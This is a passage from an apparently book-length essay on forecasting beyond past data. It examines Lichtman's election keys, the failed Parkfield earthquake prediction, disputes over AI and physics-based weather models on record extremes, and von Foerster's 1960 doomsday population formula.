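Thirteen yes-or-no answers can form 2¹³, or 8,192, patterns, and 31 elections can have produced at most 31 of them. For the rest, the forecast depends on the assumption that only the number of false keys matters, so that a scandal counts against a party exactly as much as a rival third party does. This assumption also makes the rule less flexible than it looks, because once the questions are fixed, the only number left to adjust is the cut-off of six.

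But Lichtman and Keilis-Borok also had to choose the questions. A meaningless set of 13 questions, which predicted each election no better than a coin toss, would have about a one in two billion chance of matching all 31 results. There are 355 billion ways to pick 13 questions from a list of 50, so if all of them were meaningless, about 165 would be expected to match every result by chance. They did not choose the questions at random, but they already knew who had won when they decided, for example, whether a candidate in 1896 had been charismatic.

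#### The forecasts since 1984

Lichtman has used the keys to forecast every election since 1984, and eight of his eleven forecasts were clearly right. In 2000 he chose Al Gore, who won the popular vote but lost the Electoral College. In 2016 he chose Donald Trump, who lost the popular vote but won the Electoral College. Lichtman counts both as successes and says that he stopped forecasting the popular vote after 2000. Critics have pointed to a 2016 article in which he still described the keys as forecasting the popular vote. If both elections are judged by the same standard, whether the popular vote or the Electoral College, he was right about one and wrong about the other.

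In September 2024 Lichtman forecast a win for Kamala Harris. He was unsure about the two foreign-policy keys, but even if both had gone against her, only five keys would have been false. Trump won both the popular vote and the Electoral College, so nine of Lichtman's eleven forecasts have been correct.

That is a good record, but it can't establish how good the keys are. Suppose one system is right 90 per cent of the time and another 70 per cent. The likelihood ratio for nine hits and two misses is

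(0.9⁹ × 0.1²) ÷ (0.7⁹ × 0.3²) ≈ 1.07

so forty years of forecasts hardly favour either description. The final national polls picked the winner of the popular vote about as often, although Lichtman usually committed himself months earlier.

#### Do the keys have a theory behind them?

Lichtman defends the keys against the charge of overfitting by arguing that they rest on a theory. He thinks that elections are mainly a verdict on how well the party in the White House has governed, and that campaigns matter little. Political scientists have independent evidence that voters reward and punish governing parties, especially over the economy. The theory explains why most of the keys should favour the governing party when true, and it rules out predictors such as football results. We should therefore give the keys a higher prior than 13 questions found by a purely empirical search.

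However, the theory does not imply these 13 questions, their equal weights or the cut-off of six. By the 2024 election, for example, prices had risen by about a fifth during Joe Biden's term, and many voters blamed his party. The theory would predict this, but none of the keys covers inflation. The theory may well have been right about 2024 while the keys were wrong, so evidence for the theory supports the keys only weakly.

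Lichtman blamed his wrong forecast partly on disinformation on a new scale. He may be right, but he offered this explanation after the result, and the keys include no measure of disinformation. To use the explanation in 2028, he would have to say beforehand how much disinformation is enough to overturn a forecast.

### The Parkfield earthquakes

Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 struck near Parkfield, a hamlet on the San Andreas fault in California, in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966. The gaps were 24, 20, 21, 12 and 32 years, an average of just under 22.

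Geologists had a mechanism that could produce such a rhythm. Two plates of the Earth's crust slide past each other at a few centimetres a year, but friction locks the fault between them, so strain builds up until the fault slips. Earthquakes will come at equal intervals if the strain builds steadily, the fault always slips at the same strain, and each earthquake releases all of it. The same patch of fault also seemed to be breaking in the same way each time. Seismographs had recorded similar shaking in 1922, 1934 and 1966, and in both 1934 and 1966 a smaller shock of about magnitude 5 came 17 minutes before the main one.

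In 1985 William Bakun and Allan Lindh of the US Geological Survey forecast the next earthquake for about 1988, with a 95 per cent chance that it would come by 1993. They got such a narrow window by leaving out the 1934 earthquake, which had come a decade early, when they fitted the dates. They supposed that something had set it off without disturbing the longer schedule. If it had come in 1944 instead, the gaps between earthquakes would have been 24, 20, 21, 22 and 22 years.

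Treating all five gaps alike gives a very different forecast. Their standard deviation is 7.2 years, and the usual 95 per cent range for one more gap from the same normal distribution is

21.8 ± 2.78 × 7.2 × √(1 + 1/5)

or about 22 years either way. The 2.78 is large because a standard deviation estimated from five numbers is itself unreliable. On this calculation, the earthquake could have come at almost any time between 1966 and 2010.

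The Geological Survey covered the area with instruments. The forecast window ended in 1993, but the earthquake came on 28 September 2004, 38 years after the last one. Its size and location were as expected, but it started at the opposite end of the patch from the 1934 and 1966 earthquakes, broke in the other direction and had no magnitude 5 foreshock.

The gradual build-up of strain is still the accepted explanation for the earthquakes. The forecast failed because it also assumed that the fault always gives way at the same strain and releases all of it, and five intervals between earthquakes were too few to test that properly. The original pattern may also have been partly luck, since California has many stretches of fault and geologists were bound to notice the most regular one. In 1994 someone could reasonably have concluded that the sequence had ended. The mechanism was a good reason to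 doubt that, because the plates were still moving, but it was a poor guide to when the next earthquake would come.

### Weather beyond the record

Weather forecasters can compare two kinds of model on the same events. Physics-based models divide the atmosphere into boxes and use equations to calculate how air, heat and moisture move between them. The equations are the same on a record-breaking day as on any other. AI weather models are neural networks trained on decades of past weather. They predict the state of the atmosphere some hours ahead, then repeat the step to forecast further into the future. They are much faster than physics-based models and are now often more accurate on average.

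AI and physics-based weather models differ only in part. Most AI models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) produces by combining observations with a physics-based model. Physics-based models also rely on approximate formulas for processes smaller than a grid box, such as those inside clouds.

#### Training without the strongest storms

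Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested whether an AI model could forecast a storm stronger than any it had learned from in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025). They used FourCastNet, one of the earlier AI weather models, and removed every moment from its 1979 to 2015 training data when sea-level air pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals. Because pressure is lower in stronger storms, this took out roughly all tropical cyclones of Categories 3 to 5, along with a quarter of the data.

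Losing a quarter of the data might itself do harm, so the researchers also made a training set with a random quarter removed and the strong cyclones left in. Two more sets lacked strong cyclones only in the western Pacific or only in the North Atlantic. With the full data, that made five training sets, and the researchers trained five networks on each. They tested the networks on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023, whose pressure fell below 970 hectopascals.

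Almost all the forecasts of Hurricane Lee in 2023 from networks trained on strong cyclones had the central pressure falling below 970 hPa, while networks trained without them never forecast a pressure below 980 hPa. When Sun and colleagues started the forecast from a storm already stronger than any in the training data, the networks trained without strong cyclones predicted that it would weaken. These networks did as well as the others on ordinary weather, weak cyclones and the paths of strong cyclones, so a forecaster could not have spotted the problem from their usual performance.

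The versions with a gap in only one ocean did much better. They forecast that all the test storms in that ocean would strengthen, and many of the forecast pressures were well below 970 hPa. The version trained without strong western Pacific cyclones matched the fully trained one on 3 of 13 storms there. So these networks could use what they had learned about strong cyclones in one ocean to forecast them in another.

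Even the training data without strong cyclones included many storms with pressure below 988 hPa, because deep lows are common outside the tropics, but those storms did not help the networks. Tropical cyclones get their energy from heat released as water vapour condenses, whereas mid-latitude lows get theirs mainly from contrasts between warm and cold air, so pressure and wind are related differently in the two kinds of storm.

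#### The Dubai rainfall

On 16 April 2024, Dubai Airport received 144 millimetres of rain, about a year and a half's worth, according to Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier in *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates*. Averaged over a square 100 kilometres across, the rain reached 60 millimetres in 12 hours. The highest total for that area in the AI models' training data was 33 millimetres.

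GraphCast, an AI model from Google DeepMind, forecast a peak of 55 millimetres five days ahead and 41 millimetres eight days ahead. Another model, FuXi, predicted only about 25 millimetres five days ahead but 44 the day before. ECMWF's physics-based model also forecast the storm fairly well.

In *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) set out to distinguish two ways an AI model might have managed this. It might have *extrapolated*, working out from Dubai's weaker storms what a stronger one would do. Or it might have applied what it had learned from equally strong storms of the same kind elsewhere, which they call *translocation*.

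They think GraphCast applied what it had learned from storms elsewhere to Dubai. The Dubai storm was a mid-latitude low, and the training data contained many such storms in the Northern Hemisphere with as much rain or more. Even six hours ahead, GraphCast's forecast for Dubai was sensitive to conditions across much of the globe, which suggests that its training could have connected Dubai's rain with weather in distant places.

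This evidence is indirect. A direct test would remove the similar storms and train GraphCast again, which Sun and colleagues judged would take too much computing. Instead, they checked five of the heaviest rainstorms of this type from 2020 to 2023 for signs of extrapolation. These storms brought 90 to 100 millimetres of rain in 12 hours, but GraphCast's five-day forecasts peaked at 30 to 60 millimetres.

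GraphCast's underestimates count against extrapolation less than they might seem to, because the training data included a storm with 126 millimetres of rain. The events it underestimated were within the range of that data. Sun and colleagues attribute part of the underestimation to smoothing. If a network predicts heavy rain slightly in the wrong place, the usual training penalises it twice, for the rain it predicted there and for the rain it missed, so it learns to spread rain out.

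### The dispute over record-breaking weather

A larger comparison in April 2026 favoured the physics-based approach. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues identified local records for heat, cold and wind between 1979 and 2017. They then checked how well three AI models (GraphCast, FuXi and Pangu-Weather) and HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution physics-based forecast, predicted later events that broke those records.

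The AI models predicted too few record-breaking events and underestimated their intensity. Their errors were larger when an event broke the previous record by a wider margin. Zhongwei Zhang, the first author, said in the University of Geneva's *AI falls short in predicting weather extremes* that such models behave "as if they had an implicit ceiling" at the extremes of their training data. In a 2026 press release from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT), his colleague Sebastian Engelke called physics-based models "indispensable" for the most extreme events.

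#### How a perfect forecast can look too low

Three later papers dispute this conclusion, partly because of how the forecasts were scored. Suppose temperatures under a certain weather pattern average 38°C, with a standard deviation of 2 degrees, and the local record is 40°C. A forecaster who must name one number and wants the smallest squared error will choose 38°C, even though the temperature will beat the record 16 per cent of the time.

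The days that broke the record average about 41°C, so scoring only those days makes the best possible forecast look 3 degrees too low. On days above 42°C, it looks almost 5 degrees too low. The apparent error grows with the size of the record, as Zhang and colleagues found, even though this forecaster has no upper limit on the temperatures it can predict. A forecaster who always predicted 41°C would look excellent on the record days but be 3 degrees too high on average across all days.

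Statisticians call this the *forecaster's dilemma*. It matters for the three AI models because their training pushes their forecasts towards the average of the possible outcomes. HRES simulates one possible outcome, which can be above or below that average.

In *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (June 2026), Biegert, Allen and colleagues tried to remove this difference. They converted each model's single-number forecasts into probabilities, assuming only that higher forecasts should go with higher outcomes. A forecast of 38°C for a day that reaches 41°C is too low, but it is still very informative if the model gives it only for such days. They then scored the probabilities of exceeding the record on every day of the test, so false alarms counted as well as misses.

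GraphCast beat HRES for every variable, type of record and forecast length in 2020, with about 20 million forecasts for each variable and forecast length. Biegert and colleagues fitted the conversion to the same year they scored, so these scores measure what a forecaster could get out of a model under ideal conditions. When they fitted it to 2018 and 2019 instead, for Pangu-Weather and HRES, the ranking was largely the same for the most extreme 1 per cent of values. But they also report parallel work on records in 2022, in which HRES did best at short range but not consistently at longer range.

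Scoring explains only part of the result. Zhang and colleagues were right that the AI models' raw forecasts understate many records, so someone who takes the forecasts literally will underestimate those events.

#### Forecasts that give probabilities

Newer AI models produce an *ensemble*, a set of different forecasts whose spread shows how likely each outcome is. Two papers from October 2026 compare these models with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. This avoids comparing an average with a single simulation.

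Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, looked at heat over land in 2022. They tested two AI models, GenCast and WeatherNext 2, and also a version of the physics-based ensemble with a standard statistical correction. The Brier score in the first row is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and what happened, counted as 1 for a record and 0 otherwise:

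| | Physics-based | Physics-based, corrected | GenCast | WeatherNext 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement in Brier score for records, three days ahead | (baseline) | 14% | 21% | 24% |
| Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble | 39–45% | 9–16% | 11–21% | 9–17% |

The correction alone removed most of the complete misses. Many of the physics-based model's failures therefore came from ensembles that were too cool and too narrow, which a forecasting centre can fix without AI. The AI models still scored better overall. Their advantage was smaller when forecasts were checked against 5,778 weather stations (7 to 10 per cent three days ahead), and they completely missed about half of the station records.

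*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) compared four AI ensembles with the physics-based one on heat, cold and wind, also over land in 2022. Two days ahead, the AI models' scores for the range beyond the old record were 18 to 34 per cent better for heat and 34 to 41 per cent better for cold. Ten days ahead, the advantages fell to 2 to 10 per cent for heat and 9 to 17 per cent for cold. For wind, three of the models were 16 to 19 per cent better at two days, but the fourth, a small version of GenCast, was 29 per cent worse.

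Van Velthoven and colleagues then raised the threshold to two standard deviations above the old record, based on how much each place's monthly maximum varies from year to year. For heat, the AI models' advantage grew to between 55 and 62 per cent, whereas it should have shrunk if there were a limit on how extreme a value they could predict.

This is weaker evidence against a ceiling than it sounds, because the whole data set had only 28 cases of heat that extreme, and neighbouring cases may belong to the same heatwave. The physics-based ensemble predicted such heat about eight times too often, so the AI models did better mainly because they raised fewer false alarms. There were 203 cases of extreme cold, and when such cold did occur, WeatherNext 2's errors were about half those of the physics-based model.

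#### What remains in dispute

The ranking depends partly on which data count as the truth. ERA5 and ECMWF's operational analysis both estimate the weather that occurred, but they often differ on which records were set. Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 heat records for 2022 in ERA5 and 795,818 in the operational analysis, with 317,268 in both. Their two AI models lost most of their lead when scored against ERA5. In Van Velthoven and colleagues' test, the three models trained only on ERA5 lost their advantage on heat records when scored against the operational analysis, though they generally regained it for more extreme heat. AI models seem to do best when scored against the data they were trained on, so the weather stations provide a fairer test.

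The results for wind are less settled than those for temperature. When Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison of single forecasts for 2020, HRES had smaller errors on record winds whichever data they used. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) found that WeatherNext 2 located tropical cyclones better than the physics-based ensemble for about 90 per cent of 41 storms in 2025. However, both AI models in that comparison tended to underestimate the strongest winds, and the physics-based ensemble was more accurate on these.

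None of these comparisons settles whether AI models can extrapolate. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026) points out that a local record may not be new to a model trained on global data. For example, a temperature never reached in London may be routine in Madrid. Van Velthoven and colleagues add that a state of the atmosphere can be unfamiliar to a model without breaking any record. Wessel and colleagues state that their results do not rule out a failure to extrapolate.

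The findings of the October papers and the cyclone experiment can therefore all be correct. Probabilistic AI models may forecast most heat records better than physics-based models do, because most of those records resemble events elsewhere, and still fail on an event unlike any other. Training one of the newer models without the strongest events, as Sun and colleagues did with FourCastNet, would test this more directly than another year of records.

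### What makes an event unprecedented

The controlled experiment and the Dubai study suggest that distance from the local record is a poor guide to when an AI model will fail:

| Event | Similar events in the training data | AI forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Category 5 cyclones, strong ones removed everywhere | None of the same kind | Far too weak |
| Category 5 cyclones, strong ones removed from one ocean | In other oceans | Often strong enough |
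| Dubai, 2024 | Elsewhere in the hemisphere | Close from GraphCast, low from FuXi |
| Five of the heaviest rainstorms, 2020–2023 | Yes, including a heavier one | Far too weak |

The last row shows that a precedent does not guarantee a good forecast. An event's rarity does not reliably predict forecast quality either. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compared Pangu-Weather, an AI model, with ECMWF's model on 104 typhoons. Pangu-Weather's average position error was 9 per cent larger than that of ECMWF's model for the 14 typhoons that turned suddenly, but 33 per cent smaller for the 7 that looped, which were rarer. With so few storms, either figure could be partly due to chance.

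To decide whether a past event is a precedent, a forecaster has to know which similarities matter. A search for low pressure would have turned up thousands of useless precedents for a Category 5 cyclone, because they were storms of another kind. Meteorologists can tell the two kinds apart because they know what drives each one. Forecasters faced the same problem in the 2024 election. The number of false keys was well within the range of the previous 31 elections, so the keys gave Lichtman no reason for extra caution. Someone who thought inflation mattered would have looked for precedents among elections held after prices had risen sharply, such as 1980, when the governing party lost.

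An event can also be new relative to a theory if it depends on something the theory leaves out or only approximates. The equations for moving air still apply when a storm exceeds the local record, but the approximate formulas for clouds may work less well if the storm is unlike those used to develop them. At Parkfield, a 38-year gap between earthquakes, the longest on record, contradicted the assumption that the fault always breaks at the same strain, but not the idea that moving plates load the fault.

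Good forecasts of ordinary weather are limited evidence that an AI model has learned the physics it would need for a new kind of event. In physics-based models, tiny errors at small scales grow very quickly, an effect called the butterfly effect. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, found that this rapid growth is missing from typical AI models. They also trained a network to work out past weather from present weather, with some skill up to 6.5 days back, although running the physical equations backwards fails almost at once. They argue that the AI models forecast well partly because their training data leave out the smallest and fastest processes. This helps on most days, but it means a model can forecast accurately without behaving like the atmosphere.

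One remedy is to simulate the missing precedents. In *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025) ran 400 simulations of a summer with a physics-based climate model. At intervals, an AI model forecast which simulations were heading for a heatwave, and the researchers copied those and dropped others, keeping track of the probabilities. This gave accurate frequencies for heatwaves expected once in 50,000 years. The AI model on its own got the frequencies wrong even for heatwaves expected every decade or so. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding simulated extremes like these to the training data. An AI model trained that way could learn from events that have never happened, but what it learned would be only as accurate as the physics-based simulations.

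The shopkeeper has easier options. Suppose the river has never risen above 7 feet in her records, and the forecast for next week is 9 feet. Her line predicts takings of $2,700, and nothing in her notebook contradicts it. A shopkeeper upstream, with a similar bridge and a river that has already reached 9 feet, could tell her whether the boats still came. Otherwise, she can measure the gap under her own bridge to see whether boats would still fit.

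## World population: one pattern from discovery to breakdown

In November 1960 the journal *Science* published a formula for the number of people in the world. Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian-American physicist at the University of Illinois, had worked it out with two of his students, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot:

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the population and t is the date in years. As t approaches 2026.87, or Friday 13 November 2026, the bottom of the fraction approaches zero and the predicted population grows without limit. The actual population on that date was about 8.3 billion.

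Since 1960, economists have proposed a mechanism for the pattern and tested it on other data. The pattern has also broken down, and people still disagree about when.

### Fitting the curve

*Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026) reports that von Foerster and his students started with 24 estimates of world population over the previous two thousand years. An exponentially growing population always takes the same time to double. In these estimates, the doubling time got shorter, so the team looked for a curve in which the growth rate rises with the population.

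They plotted the logarithm of the population against the logarithm of the time left until a future date. If the population is a power of the time left, the points fall on a straight line whose slope is the exponent. They had to estimate the exponent, the overall scale and the date.

With an exponent so close to 1, the population doubles each time the remaining time halves. In 1960 there were 66 years left, so the next three doublings would take about 33, 17 and 8 years, and infinitely many doublings would fit into the 66 years.

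Von Foerster's paper gave its doomsday date an error of plus or minus five and a half years, the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026) in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*. The team chose 13 November because it was von Foerster's birthday.

Even a margin of five and a half years was optimistic, because different dates can fit almost equally well if the exponent changes to match. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (Korotayev and Malkov, 2012) fitted a curve with an exponent of exactly 1 to estimates from the year 1 to 1973, and got 2014. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2001) used data up to 1998, and got 2078 from a simple power curve and 2052, plus or minus ten years, from a more elaborate one.

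Korotayev and Malkov's curve has an R² of 0.9991, but it gives only 81 million people for the year 1, when the usual estimates are two to four times higher. R² mostly measures how well the curve fits the largest numbers, which are the most recent. Korotayev and Malkov also fitted a similar curve to world economic output up to 1973, with an R² of 0.9986, and on that curve output becomes infinite in July 2005.

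### What the authors meant by doomsday

According to the paper, the population would become infinite if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. Von Foerster did not expect this to happen. Time reported in 1960 that he was using the equation to show that accelerating growth leads to trouble however good the food supply. He wanted governments to keep the population at a chosen level, for example by heavily taxing families with more than two children.

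Rocha, who discussed the paper with von Foerster, thinks he was also making the point that extending a trend from past data will eventually fail, because people can respond to the trend (*Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, 2026). But von Foerster never said publicly how much of the paper was a joke. *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* (MacEachern, 2026), by a historian who has read von Foerster's papers, describes how he defended the article in *Science* against critical letters. He wrote a withering reply to one letter, then had to revise it in a hurry when the editors told him that the letter was a joke.

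The strongest objection to the formula is that births have a biological limit. In the 1960s the countries with the highest birth rates had about 50 births a year for every 1,000 people, so the world's population could not have grown by much more than 5 per cent a year even if nobody had died. The formula implies growth of 5 per cent in 2007 and more after that. Anyone could have worked out in 1960 that the formula would fail by then, without knowing whether people would choose smaller families.

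### More people, more ideas

The formula describes accelerating growth but does not explain it. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed a mechanism with two links. More people have more ideas, and better technology lets the same land support more people. Korotayev and Malkov set out his model, which starts with total output:

Y = A × N^α

Y is output, A is the level of technology and N is population. The amount of land is fixed, so α is less than 1 and each extra person adds less than the one before. Kremer assumed that people have more children whenever output per person rises above a subsistence level y, until it falls back to y. Setting Y/N equal to y gives the population that the technology can support:

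N = (A/y)^(1/(1 − α))

If α is 1/2, for example, doubling A quadruples the population. In terms of growth rates,

growth rate of N = (growth rate of A) / (1 − α)

For the second link, he assumed that each person has the same chance of inventing something, and that everyone can use an invention once it exists. Technology then grows at a rate proportional to the number of people:

growth rate of A = g × N

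Combining the two gives

growth rate of N = g/(1 − α) × N

A population whose percentage growth rate is proportional to its size follows von Foerster's curve with an exponent of 1. His fitted constant of roughly 180 billion means that each billion people add about 0.56 percentage points to the yearly growth rate. A population of three billion should therefore grow by about 1.7 per cent a year, close to the actual rate in 1960.

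The model also implies that the pattern would end if people stopped having more children as their incomes rose. In 1960 the evidence on whether richer people had more children was mixed. French families had been getting smaller since the early nineteenth century as France grew richer, but the United States was both rich and in the middle of a baby boom. Kremer's fuller model lets population growth slow once incomes are high. By 1993 he already knew that growth had slowed, so this part of the model accommodated the slowdown rather than predicting it.

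#### Islands and continents

Kremer's model also makes a prediction that does not depend on the world total. When the last ice age ended, rising seas largely cut several populations off from one another. If inventions spread within landmasses but not between them, the landmasses that started with more people should have advanced faster. Kremer assumed they all began with similar technology and a similar number of people per square kilometre, so the largest would have had the most people.

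In his model, better technology leads to a denser population. These are his approximate figures for 1500, before Europeans had much effect on the other landmasses:

| Landmass | Area (million km²) | People per km² | Technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe, Asia and Africa | 84 | 4.9 | Iron, writing, large cities |
| The Americas | 38 | 0.4 | Farming and cities, but no iron |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.03 | Hunting and gathering, with boomerangs and spear-throwers |
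| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.02–0.07 | A simpler set of tools |
| Flinders Island | about 0.001 | 0 | The inhabitants had died out |

The order of technology is as predicted. If every order had been equally likely, the chance of this would have been 1 in 120.

Ancient population figures are partly guesses. Nobody knows how many people lived on each landmass when the seas rose, so Kremer used land area instead. His figure for the Americas in 1500 is about 14 million, but other estimates go as high as 100 million. Even 100 million would be only 2.6 people per square kilometre, so the Americas would keep their place in the density ranking. Tasmania's density is too uncertain to rank against Australia's, so the test there depends on comparing tools.

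More seriously, other explanations predict much the same order. Europe, Asia and Africa had more plants and animals that people could domesticate, which would have helped even if the number of inventors made no difference. This difference matters less for Tasmania, whose wildlife was fairly similar to southern Australia's. But many archaeologists think the Tasmanians lost skills that their ancestors had, and technology never declines in Kremer's equation. The test therefore gives reasonable support to the idea that larger populations advance faster, but much less support to his equation for how fast they advance.

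Guesswork is a bigger problem when researchers use ancient figures to find the shape of the whole curve. Nielsen (2015), in *Hyperbolic Growth of the World Population in the Past 12,000 Years*, considers the estimates since the year 400 very good because independent figures mostly agree to within 10 per cent. For the year 1, the estimates differ from their average by up to 30 per cent, and earlier ones are worse. Even close agreement can mislead if the estimates share sources, and Nielsen notes that two of the main compilations do.

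Nielsen plots 1 divided by the population, which falls in a straight line if the population grows as von Foerster described. He finds one such line from 1400 to 1950 and concludes that the Industrial Revolution had no effect on population growth. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, makes the same kind of plot from a different compilation and finds that the line became about four times steeper around 1700. He attributes the change to industry and fossil fuels. If he is right, Kremer's g was not constant, and the smooth curve through two thousand years hides a regime shift.

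### When did the formula fail?

The formula gives a growth rate as well as a population. Taking the logarithm of both sides and finding its rate of change gives

growth rate = 0.99 / (2026.87 − t)

The table compares both with the UN's estimates for the middle of each year, from UN Population Division's *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024):

| Year | Formula (billions) | UN (billions) | Error of formula | Growth, formula | Growth, UN |
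|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.81 | 3.02 | −7% | 1.5% | 1.6% |
| 1975 | 3.62 | 4.07 | −11% | 1.9% | 1.8% |
| 1990 | 5.10 | 5.33 | −4% | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| 2000 | 7.01 | 6.17 | +14% | 3.8% | 1.3% |
| 2010 | 11.24 | 7.02 | +60% | 6.0% | 1.3% |
| 2020 | 28.63 | 7.89 | +263% | 15.5% | 0.9% |

During the 1960s the real population grew faster than the formula implied and built up a lead of about 12 per cent. From about 1974 it grew more slowly than the formula implied, but it took almost twenty years to lose that lead. Over that time the formula was passing from too low to too high, so someone who checked only the population would have thought it was doing better in 1990 than in 1975.

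The shopkeeper would have the same problem if she judged her business by her bank balance. Her weekly takings would fall as soon as the marina took her customers, but after a few good years her balance could stay above her plan for months.

In 1987 the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby reported in *Science* that world population was still higher than von Foerster's formula predicted. It was about 7 per cent higher, but it was growing by 1.8 per cent a year rather than the 2.5 per cent the formula implied.

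The disagreement over when the formula failed comes mostly from what people compare:

- Growth stopped accelerating in the 1960s. The UN's current figures put the peak in 1963, while Johansen and Sornette, using older data, put it at 2.1 per cent in 1970. Korotayev and Malkov date the departure from the curve to the years just after the paper appeared.
- Growth fell below the rate implied by the formula in about 1974.
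- The population itself fell below the formula in about 1993, which is the date MacEachern gave Gibbs.

The earliest date is the best estimate of when the process changed, because the formula requires growth to keep accelerating. But nobody could have been sure of it at the time. Growth rates show a change sooner than totals do, but they are noisier. Suppose each population estimate has an independent error of about 1 per cent. Annual growth calculated from two estimates a year apart then has an error of about 1.4 percentage points, which is nearly as large as the growth itself. If the estimates are ten years apart, the error in annual growth is only about 0.14 points.

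In the 1970s the population grew by an average of 1.84 per cent a year, while the formula implied 1.93 per cent, a gap smaller than the likely error. In the 1980s growth averaged 1.8 per cent and the formula implied 2.4 per cent, a gap of more than four standard errors. A forecaster who tracked ten-year growth could have been confident by 1990 that the formula had failed. One who tracked the total would probably have waited until about 2000, when the error first clearly exceeded the 11 per cent reached in 1975, before the formula failed.

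Birth rates would have been an even better guide, because they also show why growth was slowing. Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children. Women had about five children on average in the 1960s. By 1990 the average was 3.3, and it has since fallen to 2.3, according to IISD's *Global Population to Peak This Century*. Incomes rose over the same period, so the part of Kremer's mechanism that failed was the link from higher incomes to more children.

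### What replaced the formula

#### A refitted curve

Yakovenko keeps von Foerster's curve for the years before 2000 and changes it so that the population can't become infinite. Near the present, his formula is approximately

N = 2.63 × 10¹¹ / √((2030 − t)² + 32²)

Long before 2030, the 32 barely changes the old curve. As 2030 approaches, the 32 stops the bottom of the fraction from reaching zero, so the population peaks at about 8.23 billion and then declines. Yakovenko fitted the curve to World Bank figures up to 2023, and it follows the data closely from 1700 onward.

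He argues that the growth had to slow down about now. On the old curve, the time over which the population changes substantially keeps getting shorter, and he thinks it can't become much shorter than a human life. On his fitted curve, this time never falls below 64 years, which is about a lifetime. The 2030 population peak follows from the formula he chose rather than from this limit, because the formula requires the peak to come at the date when the old curve would have become infinite.

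The Russian physicist Sergei Kapitza had earlier removed the infinity with a different formula, in which the yearly increase peaks at that date and the population then levels off without declining. Yakovenko rejects this formula because the actual increase peaked too early to match his date of 2030. That is a fair objection to Kapitza's formula, but not evidence that the population will fall as quickly as it rose.

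#### Projections from births, deaths and ages

UN demographers start from the number of people of each age and sex. To move forward a year, they:

1. subtract the expected deaths at each age and make the survivors a year older;
2. multiply the number of women at each age by the birth rate for that age to get the number of newborns;
3. add migrants and subtract emigrants for each country, which cancels out for the world as a whole.

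The arithmetic always holds, so the projection can be wrong only if the starting figures or the assumed rates are wrong. It also captures how a population can keep growing after families shrink to replacement size, which a curve fitted to the total leaves out. For example, a population might have 100 people under 30, 80 aged 30 to 59 and 60 aged 60 to 89, with everyone living to 90. If each generation from now on has just enough children to replace itself, the three groups will have 100, 100 and 80 people after 30 years, and 100 each after 60 years. The total will have risen from 240 to 300.

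United Nations (2024) projects that the world's population will peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. The head of the UN Population Division puts the chance of a peak this century at about 80 per cent (quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *World population is projected to grow from 8.2 billion to a peak*, 2024).

The UN's record is good, but not quite as good as it looks, because two errors largely cancelled. In 1958 it projected about 6.3 billion people for 2000, which was within about 2 per cent of the real figure and far better than von Foerster's 7 billion. But it projected too few people for 1975, 3.8 billion when there were nearly 4.1 billion, and then too much growth from 1975 to 2000, about 2 per cent a year while the real rate was below 1.7 per cent.

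More recently the UN has tended to overestimate future population. Its 2024 projection for 2100 is 700 million lower than its projection from a decade earlier. Economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick expect birth rates to fall faster than the UN does. Their model gives a population peak of 9 billion in 2056, according to a Chinese news report, 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026).

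#### Checking them in 2026

The UN usually revises its population figures every two years, but the 2024 revision was still the latest when *Rejecting Demographic Arithmetic* (Chamie, 2026) cited it in late November 2026. That revision gives about 8.3 billion people for mid-2026, while Yakovenko's curve gives about 8.18 billion. The population therefore seems to have already passed the curve's maximum of 8.23 billion.

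This is not decisive, because the UN's figure for 2026 is a projection from earlier data, and official estimates differ. The UN estimated that the population reached eight billion in November 2022, while US government statisticians put the date in September 2023. The World Bank figures that Yakovenko used are also slightly lower than the UN's.

The growth rates are much further apart. His curve implies growth of about 0.3 per cent in 2026, and the UN's figure is about 0.8 per cent. There are now about 130 million births a year and a little over 60 million deaths. For the population to peak in 2030, births would have to halve or deaths double within four years.

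His forecast for later years is even harder to reconcile with the ages of people alive today. The curve falls to 5.8 billion by 2062. About half of the people alive today are under 31, and if nine in ten of them survive until 2062, they will number about 3.7 billion. Even if everyone now over 31 has died by then, the forecast allows for only 2.1 billion people born after today, or about 16 years of births at the present rate. Without a catastrophe, the number of births would have to collapse almost at once for the forecast to be right.

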